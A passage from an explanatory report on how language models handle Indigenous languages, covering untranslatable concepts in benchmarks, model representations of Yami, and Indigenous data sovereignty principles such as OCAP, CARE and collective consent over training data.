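Translating an existing test into an Indigenous language may not work either. Hsieh and Lian argue that some concepts can't be translated without loss. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīn kǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's effort but has different implications depending on who says it to whom. A model that always translated it as "good job" would lose those distinctions, but could still get full marks on a test that accepts only that translation.

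One paper defines a concept as unalignable if no mapping into the other language can both match its average use and keep uses that are close together in one language close in the other. The paper doesn't yet measure this for any concept. Its main evidence is a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 204 languages, where language family predicted translation quality about as well as the amount of available data did. Languages with little data are concentrated in certain families, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

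Hsieh and Lian also examined how nine models internally represent Yami, the language of Taiwan's Indigenous Tao people. The models' internal states grouped Yami with related languages and with others that have little data. But altering the neurons that seemed specific to a language had no clear advantage over altering random ones. A model may therefore represent Yami as similar to these languages without being able to use it well.

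Who writes a test also matters. For *Global PIQA*, second-language speakers of Hawaiian wrote 100 questions, and native speakers checked them. The writers distinguish Hawaiian ways of thinking from foreign ones and warn that choices about data can "risk importing external frameworks".

### Who decides what models may learn

Coverage measures treat missing data as a defect, but some communities may not want their knowledge in training data, or may want to set conditions on its use. Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre developed the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains that these principles require that Indigenous communities own and control data about their people. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics,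 according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a study of Indigenous knowledge in academic writing. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites similar principles from Sámi and Australian Indigenous groups.

Under these principles, consent is collective. An elder may agree to a recording but have no right to release a story that belongs to the whole clan. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), about missing and murdered Indigenous people, quotes a call for Indigenous "data keepers" because the data is "sacred to us".

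Making data open isn't enough to satisfy these principles. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a collection can be fully open and still violate a community's authority over it. The language coalition of September 2026 may face this conflict, because it promises both open licences and community control. Once a community releases recordings under an ordinary open licence, it has little say over who trains models on them.

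Restrictions on data use are difficult to enforce. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project prohibits unauthorised data mining, and *IKTRACE* reports that the project once demanded the deletion of improperly extracted data from AI repositories. Deleting a copy doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes labels that attach a community's permissions to the data, but these work only if developers respect them.

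When a community withholds its data, members who want an assistant in their own language may have to go without one, and the community may disagree about who has the authority to refuse. A model will still answer questions about the community, using what outsiders have written. An audit of coverage should record whether a community has withheld its data, because a developer has no right to fill that gap without permission.
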